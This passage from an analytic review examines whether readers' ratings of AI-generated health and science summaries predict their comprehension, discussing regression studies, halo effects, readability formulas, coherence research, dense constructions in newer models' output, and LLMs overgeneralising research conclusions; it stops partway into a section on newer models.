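Within each system, ratings predict comprehension scores perfectly, and each extra rating point goes with a score 10 percentage points higher. But both systems have an average rating of 4, while the average score is 70% for A and 60% for B. Anyone choosing between the systems by average rating would miss this difference in comprehension.

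Pooling the six readers would hide the problem, because the correlation between their ratings and scores is still 0.85. The worse system can even get higher ratings. If A's readers had each rated it one point lower, at 2, 3 and 4, ratings would still predict scores perfectly within each system, but B would be rated a full point higher than A.

It is harder to test whether ratings predict which texts readers understand better, because a text's average comprehension score also depends on how hard its questions are. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) makes this point and adds that one text can be easier to read than another without any difference in comprehension scores. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) examined 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful of two AI-written plans.

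Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes such as heart attacks. According to the guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a good surrogate needs evidence that patients with better results on the surrogate also have better outcomes, and that treatments improving the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

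Even when a surrogate measure predicts an outcome among individual patients, a treatment's effect on the surrogate may not predict its effect on the outcome. *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* explains that a treatment may change the surrogate without changing the outcome. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, agencies that decide which treatments to fund give most weight to the link between treatments' effects on the surrogate and their effects on the outcome. For generated text, a rating is the surrogate, comprehension is the outcome, and the choice of system is the treatment. Most of the published evidence covers only how individual readers' ratings relate to their comprehension scores.

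### The regression in the 2025 study

Guo and colleagues measured this link with a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for several answers from each reader and several readers for each paper:

score = β₀ + β₁ × rating + u + v + ε

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| score | The share of the three questions that one reader answered correctly about one summary |
| β₀ | The expected score for a reader who gave an average rating |
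| rating | The reader's rating, in standard deviations above or below the average |
| β₁ | The expected change in score when the rating is one standard deviation higher |
| u | How far this reader's scores tend to be above or below other people's |
| v | How far scores on this paper tend to be above or below those on other papers |
| ε | Everything else, including lucky guesses |

The researchers fitted the model separately for each of the five ratings, both to all 1,346 sets of answers and to the 459 that passed their stricter checks. These are the values of β₁:

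| Rating | Strict subset | All answers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Background information | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Coherence | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| Informativeness | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Simplicity | 0.037 | 0.034 |

All ten coefficients are statistically significant but small. The paper describes the scores as "normalized" without giving their range, but the confidence intervals are about as wide as they should be if scores ran from 0 to 1. On that scale, a coefficient of 0.037 means 3.7 percentage points. A reader whose simplicity rating was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 7.4 points higher than a reader whose rating was one standard deviation below, which is less than a quarter of the 33 points that one question was worth.

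Dividing the coefficients by the standard deviation of the scores, about 0.34, gives correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.14. Ratings therefore accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in scores. This is partly because a three-question test is very imprecise, but the ratings still predicted scores too weakly to show which readers had understood a summary.

The coefficients also combine two patterns. A reader may give higher ratings to the summaries they understand better, which would mean they can judge their own understanding. Or people who generally give high ratings may also be better readers, which would not show whether they can judge their understanding of a particular summary. The term u allows for differences in how well people score but not in how generously they rate. To separate the patterns, the researchers could have used two predictors: each reader's average rating and the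 difference between each rating and that average.

The model has no term for the version of the summary, so it can't show whether better-rated versions were better understood. In the invented example with systems A and B, adding a term for the system would show that B's readers scored 10 points lower than A's readers who gave the same rating. A similar term in the 2025 analysis would have shown how much of the human summaries' advantage the ratings did not reflect.

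Readers gave all five ratings after answering the questions, which may have strengthened the association. *Judgments of Learning Following Retrieval Practice Produce Minimal Reactivity Effect on Learning* cites a meta-analysis of 115 studies in which people judged their understanding of texts considerably more accurately after a practice test. *The Role of Answer Justification in Multiple-Choice Testing* likewise says that people tend to judge their performance more accurately after a test than before it, probably because they remember how answering the questions went. Ratings collected without a quiz, as most are outside experiments, might predict comprehension even less well.

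Guo and colleagues suggest that developers with limited resources should focus on faithfulness, background information and coherence, because those ratings had the largest coefficients in the strict subset. The data don't support that ranking. The coefficients for faithfulness (95% interval 0.016 to 0.079) and simplicity (0.004 to 0.071) are practically indistinguishable, and simplicity ranked last in the strict subset but second in the full set of answers.

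They also treat the coefficient for background information as evidence that adding background helps readers. That may well be true, but the causation could run the other way, since people who understand a summary are more likely to feel that it gave them enough background.

### Higher ratings and scores with no correlation between them

In ReLay, Chan and colleagues' study of personalised summaries, the summaries that people understood better also received higher ratings, but the ratings did not predict which people had understood more.

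The study had three stages, and participants could leave after each one. The first two covered three expert-written summaries and the third covered three personalised ones, with four questions on each summary. Of the 128 eligible people who completed a background survey, 83 finished the first stage, 68 the second and 50 the third. Those 50 may have been unusually motivated, although this would affect the results for both kinds of summary equally.

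Their average score rose from 9.03 out of 12 with the expert-written summaries to 9.83 with the personalised ones. The average ratings, on a five-point scale, rose too:

| Quality | Expert-written | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Explains unfamiliar concepts | 3.82 | 4.27 |
| Focuses on what matters to the reader | 3.97 | 4.35 |
| Feels tailored to the reader | 3.73 | 4.09 |
| Simplicity | 4.21 | 4.50 |
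| Suits the reader's level of knowledge | 4.13 | 4.42 |
| Background information | 3.93 | 4.19 |
| Faithfulness | 4.05 | 4.28 |
| Coherence | 4.15 | 4.34 |
| Informativeness | 4.21 | 4.38 |

No correlation between participants' ratings and their scores exceeded 0.08 in either direction. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that perceived quality does not reflect actual understanding.

Four invented readers show how both averages can rise without any correlation:

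| Reader | Rating, expert-written | Score, expert-written | Rating, personalised | Score, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Ben | 3 | 10 | 4 | 11 |
| Cara | 4 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Dev | 4 | 10 | 5 | 11 |

Cara and Dev are generous raters, while Ben and Dev are good readers. Generosity and ability are unrelated here, so the correlation between ratings and scores is zero for each kind of summary. But everyone rates the personalised summaries one point higher and answers one more question about them correctly, so every reader gives the higher rating to the kind they understand better. These increases don't change the correlation within each kind because they are the same for everyone.

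Ratings can therefore be useful for comparing summaries even when their correlation with comprehension across readers is zero. In ReLay, choosing between the two kinds of summary by average rating would have meant picking the one with higher comprehension scores. The same is true of Google's trial of its Gemini model, where readers' confidence and accuracy both rose overall.

The near-zero correlations are also imprecise. With 50 people, a correlation of 0.08 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.35. That range includes the weak association that Guo and colleagues found, so the two studies may have measured the same small effect.

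High test scores and ratings may also have hidden some of the association between ratings and comprehension. Ten of the 50 participants answered all 12 questions about the personalised summaries correctly, so the test could not distinguish how well each of them understood the summaries. Most ratings were also close to the top of the scale.

Imprecise measurement lowers a correlation further, by an amount that depends on the reliability of the two measures (how consistently each would separate the same people if repeated):

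observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of test)

The ratings in ReLay were very consistent with each other (above 0.90). If the 12-question test had a reliability of 0.5, which is only a guess, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.20, and an observed correlation of 0.08 would imply a true one of 0.12. More reliable tests would probably raise the observed correlation, but these figures give no reason to expect a strong one.

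### Why the gains in ReLay may have separate causes

The gain in comprehension has a serious problem, because Chan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the test questions when it wrote the personalised summaries. They told it to include whatever a careful reader would need to work out every correct answer, and to avoid statements that would support the wrong ones. The experts who wrote the Cochrane summaries had no such help. Their summaries did have a partial advantage, because the researchers generated the questions from the abstract and the expert-written summary together and required that the summary alone be enough to answer them.

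The model could make its text cover the tested material, as in Karell and colleagues' first history experiment, so the higher scores are weak evidence that people generally understand such text better.

People may have scored higher because the personalised summaries prepared them for the test questions, and rated those summaries higher because they were shorter and answered what people had asked the chatbot. Ratings and scores would then have risen together for unrelated reasons, and might not if a model wrote the summaries without seeing the test.

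Reading order is another possible cause, since everyone read the expert-written summaries first. Chan and colleagues found no consistent improvement from one summary to the next within either type, which makes practice a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

The conversations with the chatbot probably affected scores as well, sometimes lowering them. Five people lost more than one point with the personalised summaries. One of them had discussed a review of programmes in childcare centres. The review had found little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity, but the chatbot described what such programmes often include, and the participant then chose answers that contradicted the review's conclusions. Another, who lost three points, had asked only for definitions and then missed several questions about treatment results. However, these five had started with an average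 of 11 out of 12, so some would probably have scored lower the second time anyway.

### Ratings that reflect one overall impression

Readers who like a text tend to rate it highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. In ReLay, the four ratings of how well a summary suited the reader covered matters as different as explaining unfamiliar concepts and focusing on what the reader found important, yet they correlated at 0.72 for the expert-written summaries and 0.80 for the personalised ones.

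The design effect applies to similar ratings as well as to similar answers. If every pair of the nine ratings in the study also correlated at 0.72, the design effect would be 1 + 8 × 0.72, or 6.76. The nine ratings would then carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ratings (9 / 6.76), and the readers' preference for the personalised summaries on all nine qualities would be much weaker evidence than nine independent findings.

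The same caution applies to the regressions in the 2025 study. Each model contained only one rating, so all five coefficients could reflect the same general impression. Putting all five ratings into one model would show whether any of them added information that the others didn't. But if they are as closely related as those four ratings in ReLay, a clear answer would require many more readers.

Ratings of different qualities can move together and still be correct, because a careful writer will often produce text that is simple, coherent and accurate. Researchers need to change one quality at a time to find out how much of the correlation comes from readers rather than the text. For example, they could put the same sentences in a worse order and see whether readers also rate the vocabulary as harder.

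Guo and colleagues came close to this by asking GPT-4 for versions that emphasised different qualities, but readers' ratings did not match the qualities requested. The only significant difference from the human-written summaries was that readers rated the version meant to be informative lower for background information. Either the versions differed too little or readers didn't notice the differences, and the ratings don't show which.

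### Readers who called themselves experts

Before answering the questions in the 2025 study, readers said whether they were new to the topic, somewhat familiar with it or experts in it. The self-described experts scored lowest on comprehension.

Guo and colleagues report that 64% of readers somewhat familiar with the topic answered at least two of the three questions correctly. They then report that 53% of readers new to the topic and 21% of experts answered "more than two" correctly. Taken literally, "more than two" means all three, so the percentages would not be comparable. But the average score across all readers was 54%, which makes it unlikely that over half of the newcomers answered all three correctly. The researchers may have meant "at least two" throughout.

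They suggest that overconfidence made the experts less careful, and these readers did tend to spend less time on the task. But few of them can have been experts in the usual sense, because the study excluded anyone who had trained in medicine, shadowed hospital staff or taken a graduate biology course. Some people may have been overclaiming, which *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* defines as professing knowledge or abilities that one does not or cannot have.

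Careless clicking could produce the same result. Suppose 20 of 100 readers choose among the three options at random, while only 2 of the 80 careful readers call themselves experts. About 7 of the careless readers will pick "expert", so most of the 9 "experts" won't have been paying attention. We could then learn little about confidence or knowledge from their low scores.

In ReLay, people who said they were more familiar with the topics also scored lower on both kinds of summary. Chan and colleagues again suggest overconfidence as the explanation. The support is weak because the result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of associations they tested. Still, neither study supports using self-rated familiarity to measure what readers already know.

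### Whether ratings can rank systems

Ratings seem most reliable when the versions differ greatly. In the Italian study, readers rated GPT-4's discharge letters as much easier than the doctor's original and also understood them better. The 2025 study compared texts that were all meant to be plain, and readers' comprehension differed in a way their ratings did not reflect.

*Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024) shows that whether ratings predict comprehension can also depend on who is reading. The researchers compared original texts with versions simplified by trained editors and versions simplified by a program less capable than current LLMs. People rated each text before seeing any quiz questions, so the quiz could not influence their ratings.

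Among readers without disabilities, both ratings and scores clearly favoured the editors' versions. These readers found the program's versions about as easy as the originals but probably understood them slightly less well. The evidence for this difference in understanding was weak, partly because they answered 93% of all questions correctly and about half of the questions were too easy to reveal differences between readers.

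Readers with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly. They rated the program's versions as slightly easier than the originals, although the program's changes had little effect on their comprehension. Their ratings also showed the benefit of the editors' work less clearly than their test scores did. The researchers suggest that some of these readers stopped reading and then rated more or less at random. Random answers on a multiple-choice test lower scores to the level of guessing, but a random rating can look like a favourable opinion. Ratings may therefore be least reliable for some of the people who most need simpler text.

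A proper test of whether ratings can rank systems would need both ratings and comprehension scores for many systems. *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (2023) illustrates the comprehension half of such a test. Its 112 participants answered 180 questions about 60 passages, reading the original, a human simplification or the output of one of nine programs, including ChatGPT. Scores ranged from 20.5% for the worst program to 78.3% for the original, with ChatGPT at 74.4%.

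The researchers found that the ranking of the programs stabilized with more than about 40 passages. That figure is probably too low, because a sample of 40 of the 60 passages already contains two thirds of the final data, so its ranking is bound to resemble the final one. With 180 answers per version, a difference between two programs would have to be about 9 percentage points to be statistically significant, even if every answer were independent. The study could identify the very bad program but could not rank the better ones.

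Even with ratings added, a study like this would need more than a few systems to test whether ratings predict comprehension, because each system provides only one average rating and one average score. With seven systems, the correlation between the two averages would have to exceed 0.75 to be significant, while with 30 systems 0.36 would be enough. The 2025 study had seven versions, six of them from the same model.

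## How wording and sentence structure affect ease and understanding

Testing readers takes time and money, so people often use readability formulas instead. These formulas estimate how hard a text is from features a program can count, such as word and sentence length. Experiments that change a text's wording, or the connections between its sentences, are a better guide to what makes it seem easy and what helps people understand it.

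### What a readability formula counts

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level is the most common formula in the health care literature, according to Leroy, Endicott and colleagues (2013), in *User Evaluation of the Effects of a Text Simplification Algorithm*. It uses only two averages:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The result corresponds to a US school grade. Here are two invented versions of the main point of the Zika study:

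- Joined: "The milk contained genetic material from the virus, but this does not prove that babies can catch it, because genetic material can remain after the virus has broken down."
- Split: "The milk contained genetic material from the virus. This does not prove that babies can catch it. Genetic material can remain after the virus has broken down."

| | Joined | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 29 | 27 |
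| Sentences | 1 | 3 |
| Syllables | 47 | 44 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 14.8 | 7.1 |

Splitting the sentence lowers the reading grade from university level to seventh grade but adds no explanation. The split version may even be harder to follow. Without "but" and "because", readers have to work out that the last sentence gives the reason for the one before it. Shuffling the words within each sentence would leave the grade at 7.1.

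Readability formulas have some value because hard texts tend to have long words and long sentences. But this pattern can fail to hold when a writer edits a text to lower its grade level, and Leroy and colleagues note that such editing sometimes makes the text more difficult. *Investigating the validity of two widely used quantitative text tools* (Cunningham, Hiebert and Mesmer, 2018) states that the features a formula counts are a valid measure of complexity only insofar as they predict a good criterion, and that text researchers have long taken this criterion to be readers' comprehension.

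Readability formulas can also give different results for the same text. Reading Rockets' *Can Readability Formulas Be Used to Successfully Gauge Difficulty of Reading Materials?* describes a study in which 360 children in grades 2 to 5 read six passages aloud. The researchers applied eight formulas to the same passages, and the grade-level estimates for one passage ranged from first to fifth grade.

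In the 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, readers understood GPT-4's summaries less well than the human-written ones, even though all six GPT-4 versions scored as significantly easier on three readability formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid. The human-written summaries' scores did not differ significantly from those of the technical abstracts. The questions were the same for every version, so a harder test does not explain the lower comprehension of GPT-4's summaries.

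Readers' ratings in that study did not show the human summaries' advantage, but the readability formulas favored GPT-4's summaries, so a journal that relied on the formulas would have had a reason to choose them. More common words can't explain the mismatch, because the share of words among the 1,000 most common in English did not differ significantly between the human and generated summaries. The generated texts must have had shorter sentences, shorter words or both.

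A formula can also fail in the opposite direction, by missing a real improvement, as it did with the Italian discharge letters.

### Familiar words

In *The effect of word familiarity on actual and perceived text difficulty*, Leroy and Kauchak (2014) suggest that readability formulas may relate poorly to understanding because they depend so heavily on word and sentence length. They studied word familiarity instead of word length. A word's length often doesn't match its familiarity. For example, "urate" has two syllables and "understanding" has four, but far more people know what "understanding" means.

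Leroy, Endicott and colleagues had already built a simplification tool on this idea. Their program flagged every word outside the 5,000 most common on the web and looked up easier alternatives in dictionaries and medical databases. A medical librarian then chose among the suggestions. For example, "Gout is a disorder of purine metabolism" became "Gout is a disease of the processing of the chemical substance called purine".

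To test the tool, the researchers recruited 99 people online. Each person read two Wikipedia texts, one on asthma and one on liver cirrhosis, with one in its original form and the other simplified. They answered questions with the text in view and took a quiz about common myths before and after reading. Later, they rated five pairs of sentences for difficulty. At the end, they listed the facts they remembered.

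| Measure | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived difficulty (1 easiest, 5 hardest) | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Questions answered correctly with the text in view | 52% | 63% |
| Improvement on the myths quiz | 9 points | 18 points |
| Recall score (correct facts minus errors) | 4.70 | 5.04 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade of the texts | 14.2 | 14.0 |

Readers found the simplified texts easier, and understood and learned more from them, but the difference in recall was not significant. The formula's scores barely changed.

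The experiment doesn't show that familiar words alone produced the gains. The librarian could not delete information, so she often added definitions, and the average text grew from 552 words to about 738. Readers may have learned as much from the definitions as from the easier vocabulary. The perceived difficulty scores came from people comparing pairs of single sentences, and nobody rated the full texts that the questions were about. A difference that is obvious side by side might go unnoticed by someone who reads only one version.

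In *A User-Study Measuring the Effects of Lexical Simplification and Coherence Enhancement*, Leroy, Kauchak and Mouradi (2013) took several abstracts and made four versions of each: the original, one with simpler words, one with better connections, and one with both. To improve the connections, they added clearer logical connectors and spacing around subtopics. The 187 participants again rated separate pairs of sentences for difficulty.

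Simpler words made the sentences seem significantly easier but had no significant effect on multiple-choice scores. Better connections raised those scores. When people had to fill in words missing from the text, they did worse on the versions with simpler words, but only for missing words such as "the" and "of", and only in texts without improved connections. This suggests that replacing words had disturbed the flow of the sentences.

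Simpler words improved readers' impressions but not their scores, which is similar to the gap in the 2025 study. Better connections did help readers, but they rated only the simpler words, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed the better connections.

The results for simpler words differ between these two experiments, possibly because the writers made the changes differently. In earlier work, the researchers had seen word replacement damage the flow of a text, so they told the librarian to choose the options that read best. Her definitions may also have helped. Someone who asks an LLM only for short, common words could get a text that seems easier but explains no more.

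### Connections between sentences

Psychologists distinguish between local and global coherence. A text has local coherence if readers can easily connect neighbouring sentences, and global coherence if they can see how everything fits an overall theme. Some researchers use "cohesion" for the features of a text that help readers make these connections.

The best-known experiments on the subject are by the psychologist Danielle McNamara and colleagues. *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* (Long, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) explains that McNamara's group increased local coherence by replacing pronouns with full noun phrases, linking new concepts to familiar ones and repeating the same terms from sentence to sentence. They increased global coherence by adding topic headings and statements that tied each paragraph to the main subject.

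*Are Good Texts Always Better* (McNamara et al., 1996) reports two experiments. In the first, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text, and they did better with versions that had more global coherence and more explanation. The second used four versions, which combined high or low local coherence with high or low global coherence. It also measured what students already knew about the subject.

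The tests covered two levels of understanding. Free recall and questions about stated facts mainly measured what students remembered of the text itself (the textbase). Inference questions, problem-solving questions and a keyword-sorting task required a situation model.

According to BYU Editing Research's *how less clarity could improve active processing* (2022), all the students recalled more from the coherent text. On the tests that required a situation model, however, students who knew a lot about the subject did better with the least coherent version, while those who knew little benefited from coherence. McNamara et al. argue that knowledgeable students had to work out the connections missing from the text, which gave them a deeper understanding. Students without the necessary knowledge could not make these connections.

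The advantage for knowledgeable readers is not very dependable. Long and colleagues found three different patterns in the group's own studies when they looked at tests of the situation model:

- Coherence made no difference.
- Knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text, and it made no difference to the others.
- Knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text, and the others did worse with it.

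Reading skill may also matter. In a later experiment with 143 college students, the less cohesive text helped only knowledgeable students who were less skilled readers. Skilled readers with the same knowledge did better with the more cohesive text. In preliminary analyses by McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, reported in *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, cohesion had no overall effect on comprehension, while prior knowledge had a strong one. Cohesion could still have helped some readers and hurt others, but the lack of an overall effect is not evidence that it did either.

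Most intended readers of a plain language summary know little about the subject, so they should benefit from clear connections between ideas. Knowledgeable readers might prefer an explicit text but learn less from it. If they rate texts by how easy they are to read, they could rate the smoother version higher even when the rougher one made them think more.

*Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies, each with about 200 people, who read summaries of research papers at three levels of complexity. Experts wrote the summaries in one study, and language models generated them in the other two. People new to a topic usually had the best reading experience with the simplest summaries. People who knew the topic better reported a similar experience at all three levels.

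But those more knowledgeable readers also skipped more sections of the simplest summaries, most often the section on a paper's limitations. They did this even in the third study, where the researchers had tried to keep the same information in every version. Someone familiar with the topic may already know what a section contains, so skipping it doesn't necessarily mean misunderstanding it. Still, the readers' ratings didn't show that they had read less.

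### Difficult constructions in newer models' text

Most of the generated text in these comparisons came from models asked to simplify difficult material. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) examines text that newer models wrote without being asked for plain language. It cites a widespread sense that AI-generated text has recently become harder to understand.

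The study covered 14 models. Nine were frontier or near-frontier models, among the most capable at the time: four of Anthropic's Claude models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families.

Twelve of the 14 models held conversations on ten everyday topics, such as renting a home or getting a dog, with another model playing the user. The nine larger models fixed bugs in five software projects and explained their work. All 14 wrote persuasive essays for seven school assignments.

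Programs then counted features that psychologists have linked to difficulty in reading. The main ones were:

| Feature | What makes it harder | Example from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | Readers can't predict the next word | "was verified red" |
| Stacked nouns | It may be unclear which nouns belong together | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Object relative clauses | The object comes before the subject and verb | "one of the best genres you could pick" |
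| Inanimate subjects | The verb normally needs a person or animal | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |
| Nouns used as verbs | Readers have to reinterpret the word | "calendar it" |
| Long dependencies | Readers must remember a word until a related one appears | "A cat who can always get up and away is" |

Some of these results overlap with older findings on health texts. *Combining NLP with Evidence-Based Methods to Find Text Metrics* (Leroy and Endicott, 2012) found that easy documents had simpler noun phrases than difficult ones, and that noun phrase complexity correlated with how hard a text seemed.

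A readability formula would not measure most of these features and might give a better score to text that has them. For example, a 20-word sentence with 30 syllables has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9.9. Deleting an optional "that" lowers the grade to 9.8, although the word may have helped readers see where a clause began.

### Round-trip translation

A text about software will contain unusual phrases whoever writes it, so counting them can't separate a model's style from the subject matter. Clark and colleagues therefore used a separate program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which should keep about the same meaning but change the wording. If a feature becomes less common after translation, the model could have expressed the same content another way but didn't.

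Rare word pairs became less common for almost all the frontier and near-frontier models in every setting. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects, and object relative clauses without "that" or "which". Object relative clauses *with* one of those words became more common, so the models seem to leave out optional words. Stacked nouns and long dependencies also became less common in conversation and coding, but not in the essays.

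Translation programs tend to replace unusual phrasing with common phrasing, which weakens the method. Even a human writer's text would probably lose some of its rare word pairs when translated through Japanese. Results from the small models partly address this concern. The changes were small or absent for the Llama models and the basic version of Olmo, so translation alone doesn't explain the large changes for the others. Putting human writing through the same process would test this more directly.

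### Comparison with human writing

Clark and colleagues also compared the models' text with human writing. All nine larger models used inanimate subjects and rare word sequences more often than the human writers did. In conversation, most of these models also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more object relative clauses without "that".

The result for inanimate subjects and rare word sequences comes only from the essays, because the researchers had no human figures for those features in conversation or coding. American students in grades 6 to 12 wrote the human essays, which had scores of 5 or 6 out of 6. A professional writer might also use rarer phrases than a 15-year-old does, so the result may not apply to human writers in general.

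The human conversation came from film and television subtitles, which seldom cover topics such as money market funds, so some of the extra stacked nouns in the models' text may reflect its topics. The round-trip comparison avoids this problem by keeping the subject the same. The case for rare word pairs and inanimate subjects is strongest because both methods support it, and the methods have different weaknesses.

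### Differences between models

The size of the effects varied considerably between models. In the Olmo family, the effects were smallest in the base model, which was trained only to predict text, larger in the version trained to follow instructions, and largest in the version trained to reason. Although the reasoning version is a small model, its effects were about as large as those of the frontier models. This suggests that the later stages of training matter more than model size.

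Newer models were not always worse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on nearly every difficult feature in every setting (19 of 21 comparisons). In eight comparisons, the 95% intervals did not overlap. The 21 results are not independent, because several came from the same ten conversations or five coding sessions, but the pattern is too consistent to dismiss as luck. Conclusions about generated text would therefore differ depending on which of the two models was used.

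### The length penalty

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics, coding and reasoning encourages dense writing. Such training rewards a model for a correct answer whether or not a person could follow the explanation. If it also penalizes long answers, the model may learn to leave out words that help readers.

They could not retrain a frontier model, so they tested the idea on a small one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into an English sentence. For a correct sentence in the right format, it received

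reward = 1 − λ × number of tokens

where λ (lambda) is the penalty for each token. Many of the sentences had two correct forms, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote", which is one token shorter.

In half the runs, the researchers also penalised the model for drifting away from its original habits, with a strength of β (beta). In theory, training should then multiply the odds of the shorter form by e^(λ/β) when the difference is one token. With β at 0.04, the value they used, a model that began with no preference would end up like this:

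| λ | Odds of the shorter form multiplied by | Share of shorter forms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 92% |

The trained models moved towards shorter forms as the length penalty rose. Without the penalty for drifting, even the smallest length penalty led them to omit "that" more than 98% of the time. People vary more, and tend to keep "that" when the next words are hard to predict.

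The pattern spread to similar phrases that the model had not been trained on, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)". It spread much less to unrelated constructions. The researchers tested four of these, and only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof". This happened only without the penalty for drifting.

This is good evidence that a length penalty *can* change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely. Clark and colleagues could not observe how the frontier models were trained, however, so it is weak evidence about what happened to those models. The shorter forms were also not necessarily hard to read, since few people would struggle with "the book the professor wrote".

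### How the gap could change direction

Clark and colleagues did not test any readers, so nobody rated the models' text or answered questions about it. Despite its title, the paper shows that the text contains features linked to difficulty but does not show that people misunderstood it. Much of the research linking those features to difficulty measured reading time or brain activity, and a reader who takes slightly longer over "calendar it" may still understand it fully.

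If these features do affect readers, they could produce a different pattern from the gap in the 2025 study. Readers may find text full of stacked nouns and odd verbs both harder to read and harder to understand, in which case ratings and scores would both fall and there would be no gap. The gap could also reverse if readers found a dense text tiring but worked through it and understood it, since they would rate it as hard but still score well.

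This is less likely for plain language summaries than for long technical conversations. The effects were smaller in the essays, which, like most summaries, came from a single request. A prompt that asks for plain writing should reduce them further. Chan and colleagues' readers rated GPT-5.2's personalised summaries as simpler than the expert-written ones, so at least one fairly recent model could still write text that felt easy when prompted to.

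Researchers could test this by giving people Opus 5's and Opus 5.5's explanations of the same material, asking them to rate both, and then testing their understanding of each with the same questions. If readers rated Opus 5.5's explanations higher and understood them better, the features that Clark and colleagues counted would be ones readers can notice for themselves.

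## Missing, overstated and false content that readers do not notice

Readers can usually tell when a sentence is awkward or an explanation is hard to follow, but they get no such warning when a summary leaves something out, because the remaining sentences may still fit together. A false sentence, such as the invented claim that mothers pass Zika to their babies through breast milk, can also be as easy to read as a true one.

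### One finding, with and without its qualification

Suppose that a trial tests a nasal spray on adults with hay fever. Those with severe hay fever sneeze less, while those with mild hay fever get no benefit. Here are two invented summaries:

- Qualified: "The spray reduced sneezing in adults with severe hay fever. It did not help adults with mild hay fever."
- Unqualified: "The spray reduces sneezing in adults with hay fever."

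Both summaries read well, and readers might even rate the unqualified one as simpler because it is shorter. Asked what the spray does, both groups would say that it reduces sneezing. But if they are asked whether it is likely to help an adult with mild hay fever, only readers of the qualified summary will say no. The others will say yes, which follows from what they read but is wrong.

### Overgeneralised conclusions

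LLMs often broaden conclusions in this way. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. It counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity, reported a result in the present tense or recommended an action. "The spray reduces sneezing" would meet the first two criteria.

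Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The summaries had more, and the number depended on the model and the prompt:

| Model | Plain request | Asked to work step by step | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

The paper's main result is that the first three models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, after subtracting the abstracts' own 20%. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse and nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion.

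Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLM summaries of the full articles with expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the LLMs (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 40% of the human summaries had such a conclusion, for example, about 76% of the LLM summaries would have one, which is 1.9 times as often, not 4.85 times.

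The researchers coded how a conclusion was worded, not whether the evidence supported it, so these figures are not error rates either. A summary of a coffee trial was counted just for changing "did not" to "does not". Other changes were more serious. One trial found that weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the dose, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo.

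### How readers take an unqualified claim

Dropping a qualification matters only if it changes what people believe. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people 18 one-sentence research conclusions. Each appeared in a general form ("statins reduce"), in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people.

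Using the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a claim applies by 0.36 points, and hedging lowered them by 0.30. These averages also include 100 sets of responses from two LLMs. Laypeople thought the general claims applied more widely than psychologists did, by 0.32 points, and more widely than biomedical researchers did, by 0.48.

The past tense also narrowed psychologists' reading of a claim more than laypeople's. Writing "reduced" instead of "reduces" therefore gives lay readers a weaker hint of the claim's limits than it gives experts. It is probably safer to state that the spray did not help people with mild hay fever than to rely on verb tense.

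### Tests on newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee finished collecting summaries in March 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six recent systems from OpenAI and Anthropic on a related task, in which they had to say whether anyone had already studied a research question and cite earlier papers. Zyskind took the 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers and kept those papers out of the search results.

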